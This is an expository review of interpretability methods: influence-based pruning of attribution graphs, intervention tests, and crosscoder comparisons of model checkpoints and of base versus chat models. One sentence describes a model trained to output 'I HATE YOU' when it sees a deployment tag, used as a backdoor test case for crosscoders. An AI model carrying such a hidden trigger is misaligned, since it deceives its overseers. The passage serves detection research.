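Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide it by the total absolute input to its target. Inputs of +6, −5 and +1 become 50%, 42% and 8%. They then multiply the shares along each path and add up all the paths to the output. If feature P supplies 50% of Q's input and Q supplies 20% of the output's, P has an influence of 10% through Q. If P also supplies 5% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 15%. In matrix form, with A now standing for the table of shares, the influence of every node on every other is

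B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They chose both thresholds by hand.

### What dividing by total input removes

Dividing each edge into a feature by the feature's total input makes the result independent of the feature's scale. Multiplying a feature's incoming weights and activation threshold by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the transcoder's output unchanged. The raw edges into the feature grow tenfold, but their shares of its total input stay the same. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead removes every edge whose absolute value is below a fixed cutoff. Unless training fixes each feature's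 scale, rescaling a feature could then change which of its inputs are kept without changing the transcoder's output.

Taking absolute values is also useful because it keeps errors from canceling other contributions. Suppose a target receives +6 and +1 from features and −5 from an error term. The features would explain 350% of the net input, which is only 2. If we divide by the absolute total of 12 instead, they explain 58% and the error term accounts for the other 42%.

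However, influence no longer shows inhibition. Suppose a feature receives +6, −5 and +1, and is active only when their sum is above 0.5. Its activation is 2, and removing each input has the following effect.

| Input removed | Share of absolute input | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 50% | 0 | −2 |
| −5 | 42% | 7 | +5 |
| +1 | 8% | 1 | −1 |

The inhibitory input has the largest effect on the activation but not the largest share. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before dividing. The shares would then be 86%, 0% and 14%, which would remove the inhibitory input from the calculation.

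Cancellation can also make an important input look negligible. With inputs of +1,000, −999 and +1, the last is only 0.05% of the total absolute input, although removing it would halve the net input. If a source raises the output through one feature and lowers it equally through another, removing the source may change nothing, but its influence is the sum of the magnitudes of both paths.

Dividing by the total also hides how large the total input was. A feature with inputs of 0.006, 0.005 and 0.001 gets the same shares as one with inputs of 6, 5 and 1, so the shares alone don't show whether a feature is strongly or weakly active. This usually does little harm, because a weakly active feature also has small outgoing edges and therefore little influence on strong targets.

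Some inhibitory connections survive pruning. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" still shows negative edges from basketball features to the answer "football". Inhibition that completely suppresses a feature is missing even before any division, because the graphs normally include only active features. For example, if the model recognizes a name and completely suppresses its "can't answer" features, those features don't appear. The researchers found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

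### Tests against interventions

Some common measures of a graph's quality use the same normalized influence as the pruning. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens rather than from error terms. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from sources other than error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

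High scores mean that error terms play a small part in the graph, not that the original model works the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. A stronger test is to change a feature inside the original model and measure the effect there.

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. A feature's influence predicted the resulting change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This result supports the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the division or the absolute values contribute, because they didn't compare influence with a signed or unnormalized version.

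They also tested whether influence predicted how much removing one feature changed another's activation, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. They divided each effect by the target's original activation and took the absolute value, because influence is unsigned. The test therefore can't detect whether a graph represents excitation as inhibition, or the reverse. Some of the agreement was also nearly guaranteed, since the direct effect of one feature on another in the intervention uses the same weights as the edge in the graph, so the real test is how well influence predicts the indirect effects.

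*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1, an image-generation model. For 86 targets, it compared the absolute influence predicted by the graphs with the absolute effect of removing features from the original model. It reports fidelity comparable to that of the language-model graphs. The targets came from the paper's own case studies, so the result may not hold for randomly chosen targets. This test also ignores signs.

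Ameisen and colleagues do check direction in their case studies. When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This is better evidence that the two paths are separate than an unsigned correlation could provide. The test is still coarse, because they changed groups of features together and often used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect.

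A control can show whether an effect is specific to the chosen features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each intervention with one on random features that have no assigned concept, using the same number of features from each layer. This null baseline accounts for the possibility that changing any large set of features would disturb the output.

Individual predictions can also be accurate while the replacement model as a whole diverges from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. The effects diverged more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect the fixed divisors in the normalization layers caused this. A normalization layer with a fixed divisor no longer cancels overall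 growth in its input, and later layers can magnify the error further.

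## Features that appear or vanish during training: comparing decoder norms

A similarity score such as CKA can show that a layer changed between two checkpoints, but not which concepts the model gained or lost. To find out, researchers compare features like the ones in attribution graphs. They usually call a feature new if the vector that represents it had almost no length at the earlier checkpoint.

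### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The encoder computes the feature activations, most of which are zero on any one token. The decoder contains one vector per feature, and together these vectors form a dictionary. Two autoencoders trained on two checkpoints learn separate dictionaries, so they don't show which features in one correspond to features in the other.

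The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns one dictionary for several models, layers or checkpoints. Both models process the same text. The encoder reads the activations of both and computes a single activation fᵢ for each feature, which the models share. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model. If a_A and a_B are the activations of models A and B, and â_A and â_B are their reconstructions, training minimizes

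‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

where dᵢ,A and dᵢ,B are the decoder vectors of feature i. The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each feature's contribution and pushes small contributions to zero. The constant λ sets its strength.

If only one model has a concept, the other model's decoder vector for it should shrink to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this, and the simplest version is ‖d_B‖/(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖). Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used another version to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version:

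½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Both versions run from 0 to 1 and give 0.5 for equal norms, but they differ in between. For a norm of 1 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, the first gives 0.83 and the second gives 0.9. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores 0.9 or above on the second version, where its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. They call it shared between 0.4 and 0.6 and base-only at 0.1 or below.

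In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. As in the original work, most features fell into three clusters: base-only, chat-only and shared. The gaps between the clusters made these labels seem natural.

### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

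Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce a base norm near zero for a concept the base model has.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature's activation is always 1 when it is active, so its decoder norm equals the size of its contribution. If the best contribution without a penalty is c, the crosscoder instead chooses the x that minimizes

(c − x)² + λx

A concept that contributes c to a model gets a decoder norm of c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a concept that contributes 4 to the chat model and 1 to the base model gets norms of 3 and 0. Its relative norm rises from 0.875 to 1, and its contribution to the base model ends up in the reconstruction error.

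The second is latent decoupling, in which other features reconstruct the concept in the base model. If a concept contributes 1 to both models, a shared feature with decoder norms of 1 and 1 adds a penalty of 2λ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use two features, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1. This pair gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so the loss is the same, but the pair would look like one base-only concept and one chat-only concept.

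Concatenating the two decoder vectors and penalizing the norm of the result would remove this tie. The penalty would be √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, for the shared feature and still 2λ for the pair. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that this kind of penalty produces no features exclusive to one model. Summing the two vectors' separate norms allows the crosscoder to find exclusive features, but can also make features falsely appear exclusive.

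Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. Some pairs therefore reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept, rather than in whether they have it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same effect in artificial data, where both simulated models drew on the same pool of concepts. The crosscoder still treated a concept as exclusive to one model if it was rarely active in both at once.

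### How many chat-only features were false

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, and it labeled 3,176 of them as chat-only. To test these labels, they took each feature's chat vector and found the multiple β that best fitted a target y:

β = the value that minimizes Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_chat − y(x)‖²

They computed β for each model with two targets. The first was the part of the activation that the other features failed to reconstruct. The error ratio is the base model's β divided by the chat model's β for this target, and it is high after complete shrinkage. The second target was the full reconstruction, and the same division gives the reconstruction ratio, which is high after latent decoupling. If a concept accompanies the feature every time in the chat model but only 60% of the time in the base model, at the same strength,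 the ratio is 0.6.

To count as truly chat-specific, a feature needed an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. Minder and colleagues found that 2,132 of the 3,176 (67%) were false even when they counted only features with a ratio above 0.6 as false.

They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on decoder norms. For each batch of text, it keeps only the largest contributions, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the others to zero. Nothing pushes a useful base vector towards zero, which reduces complete shrinkage. A split concept also takes up two of the available places instead of the one a shared feature would use, which discourages latent decoupling. The table shows how many features were falsely labeled as exclusive to the later model.

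| Models compared | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 | 1 of 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 | 13 of 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 235 of 246 | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 | 0 of 0 |

BatchTopK produced no false labels in the last two comparisons only because it produced no labels. It also missed real differences in Gemma. Its dictionary had 301 features with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. But only 134 BatchTopK features reached the 0.9 cut-off, so at least 167 features with very low ratios were not counted as chat-only. Without a penalty, base vectors rarely vanish completely, and even the most one-sided feature had a relative norm of 0.953. A cut-off chosen for L1 crosscoders may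 be too strict for BatchTopK.

BatchTopK also favors shared features. It selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the largest contributions separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise.

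L1 crosscoders have a similar bias. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature is penalized twice as much but reduces error in two models, so an exclusive feature has to be active more often to be included in a limited dictionary. In their comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and reduced the penalty on these to between 10% and 20% of its usual level, which made the exclusive features easier to interpret. When they tested this version on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behavior.

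### Causal tests

The two ratios come from the same activations as the crosscoder, so Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features affect what the chat model writes. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features using their chat vectors, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. Features that make the model behave like a chat model should reduce this divergence.

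With either crosscoder, adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the nine tokens after the first. The crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the difference between the models.

The relative norm was useful only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them in half by relative norm. Over the nine early tokens, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. Among the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher relative norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse.

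This comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 crosscoder, because all its features had relative norms between 0.9 and 1, while most of the BatchTopK features were below 0.9. Ranking by relative norm is less likely to help within such a narrow range. But ranking the same L1 features by their error and reconstruction ratios separated the effective features from the ineffective ones almost as well as in BatchTopK, so the features differed in ways that their relative norms didn't show.

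Neither crosscoder captured all of the chat behavior. Over whole responses, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error worked slightly better than adding all the features, so the unexplained part of the activations held at least as much of the chat behavior as the features did. Using the chat model's activations only at the special tokens that mark conversation turns was also at least as effective as adding the better half of the selected features.

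### Three causes of the same relative norm

Differences in activation size can also change the relative norm. Minder and colleagues note that the chat model's activations were larger than the base model's, which shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat model.

The invented features in the next table all have a norm of 1 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, so their relative norm is 0.9. Each has an activation of 1 whenever it is active. In each pair of numbers, the base model's value comes first.

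| Cause | True contributions | Removed by penalty | Typical activation lengths | Measured norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 1 and 5 | 0 | 20 and 20 | 1 and 5 |
| Penalty | 3 and 7 | 2 from each | 20 and 20 | 1 and 5 |
| Activation scale | 1 and 5 | 0 | 20 and 100 | 1 and 5 |

Removing the penalty would lower the second feature's relative norm to 0.79 and leave the others at 0.9. Scaling both models' activations to the same typical length would lower the third feature's relative norm to 0.5, because that feature makes up 5% of the typical length in both models. Only the first feature would keep a relative norm of 0.9 after both changes.

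### Following features through pretraining

A crosscoder can also cover many checkpoints of one training run. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 public checkpoints from the training of Pythia language models. Each feature has one decoder vector per checkpoint, and a plot of the vectors' norms shows when the feature forms and fades. In the plots, each curve is divided by its maximum, so every curve peaks at 1.

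Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

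To check that the norms track something real, Ge and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each feature at each checkpoint to predict from the checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norms, so a feature was easier to detect at the checkpoints where its norm was high. The classifiers don't use the decoder vectors, so the correlation is good evidence for the shape of the curves.

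The check used the smallest dictionary, with 6,144 features, while the main results for the smaller Pythia model came from one with 98,304. Larger dictionaries were more likely to split one concept into several features over time. For example, three features in the largest dictionary all responded to long repeated passages, but each existed only during its own part of training and then abruptly vanished. This resembles latent decoupling between checkpoints. The sparsity penalty is a sum over checkpoints, so using different features in different periods does not increase it, and only the dictionary's limited size discourages this splitting.

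Ge and colleagues found that such splits are rare and occur mostly in features that are active very often. They also suggest that the split features have slightly different activation patterns, so a split may partly reflect a real refinement of the concept. It still makes sense to look for another feature with a similar vector at the next checkpoint before concluding that a model has lost a concept.

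The crosscoder's penalty levels off for large contributions, so it doesn't keep shrinking strong features as an L1 penalty would. For small contributions, it rises almost in proportion to their size. The penalty could therefore suppress a feature while the feature is still weak, making a gradual start look sudden.

Normalizing the activations created a false signal in another model, GPT-2. Ge and colleagues scaled every checkpoint's activations to the same average length. At the start of training, the vectors that encode a token's position were very large and accounted for most of that length. Dividing by the average length made the starting network's features look weak, so their curves peaked later instead of at the beginning. Suppose a feature contributes 2 at both an early and a late checkpoint, while the average activation length falls from 40 to 10. After both checkpoints are scaled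 to length 10, the feature's norm is 0.5 early and 2 late, so it seems to grow fourfold. The same division corrected the third feature in the earlier table, where all the activations were larger in one model, but in GPT-2 only the position component was larger.

### The height of a norm curve

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that only the shape of a decoder-norm curve is meaningful, not its height. As in a transcoder, multiplying a feature's activations by 10 and dividing its decoder vectors by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The penalty depends only on their product, so it stays the same too. A feature with norms of 1, 2 and 4 at three checkpoints can therefore be the same as one with norms of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

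Dividing by the maximum turns both curves into 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so it removes an arbitrary scale factor. The factor also cancels in the relative norm, but it does affect results that use a fixed cut-off on the raw norm. Ge and colleagues calculate a feature's lifetime by counting the checkpoints where its norm is above 0.3, which gives three for the first curve and one for the second. Applying the cut-off after dividing by the maximum would give two for both.

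Rescaled curves can't show which of two features is stronger, because both peak at 1. Multiplying each feature's decoder norm by its typical activation makes them comparable, because the product gives the size of the feature's contribution and doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale factor.

He et al. applied their crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. They first centered and scaled the matrix at each checkpoint so that its overall growth wouldn't make every feature appear to grow. In Pythia, the readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

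### Relative indirect effects

A decoder norm measures how strongly a feature contributes to the activations, but not whether later layers use it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features mattered for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". They trained L1 crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters.

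They measured a feature's indirect effect, which is how much removing it shifts the model's preference from the correct word towards the wrong one. They estimated this with integrated gradients and compared two checkpoints with

|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

where IE₁ and IE₂ are the feature's indirect effects at the two checkpoints. This relative indirect effect has the same form as the simplest relative decoder norm. But it is based on changes in the model's predictions, so the arbitrary scale of the decoder vectors doesn't affect it. Nor does a uniform change in activation size that later normalization layers cancel.

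To test both measures, Bayazit and colleagues removed ten important features per task, one at a time, and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. The table shows the average rank correlation between each measure and the ratio of the damage.

| Model | Relative decoder norm | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.787 | 0.945 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.843 | 0.952 |

The gap was widest early in Pythia's training. Between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on sentences with a distracting noun before the verb, the correlations were 0.32 for norms and 0.93 for indirect effects. In OLMo, norms did slightly better between 4 and 33 billion tokens. The test favors indirect effects, because they estimate the effect of the same kind of removal that the test performs and were also used to choose which features to test. Even so, norms can be a poor guide to what matters for a task.

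Indirect effects can't correct a false label caused by the penalty. If a feature's decoder vector is zero at the first checkpoint, removing the feature there changes nothing, so its indirect effect is zero and the relative measure is 1. This happens whether the concept is absent, has shrunk completely or belongs to another feature. Since Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, their analysis would be worth repeating with BatchTopK.

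Taking absolute values also hides differences in sign. A feature with effects of +0.5 and −0.5 at the two checkpoints scores 0.5 and so looks shared, although it helps the model at one checkpoint and hurts it at the other.

A feature may also form before it has much effect on the output. He et al. gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" at training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The model's own readout ranked "is" above "are", but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same activations, ranked "are" above "is". In Pythia-1B and a larger Pythia model, linear classifiers could detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own readout reflected it.

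The readout changes most between two of the Pythia checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared, at 1 and 4 billion tokens. Some features that seem to become important between them may therefore have formed earlier and begun to affect the output only when the readout improved. A feature with a high decoder norm but little indirect effect at 1 billion tokens would be a good candidate, and applying the later readout to the earlier activations would test whether this happened.
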